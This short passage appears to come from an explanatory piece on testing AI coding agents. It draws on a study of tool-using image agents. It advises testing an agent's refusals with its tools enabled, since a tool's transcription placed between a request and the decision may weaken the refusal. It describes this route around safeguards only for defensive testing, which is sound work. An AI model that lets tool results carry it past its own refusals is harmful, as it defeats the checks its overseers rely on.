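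These agents used tools to examine images and did not edit software projects, and the study didn't test program diagrams. The study is still a good reason to test a coding agent's refusals with its tools switched on. It is also a reason to run any transcription check separately, before the agent starts. If the agent calls the transcriber as a tool, the transcription becomes one more result between the request and the decision.
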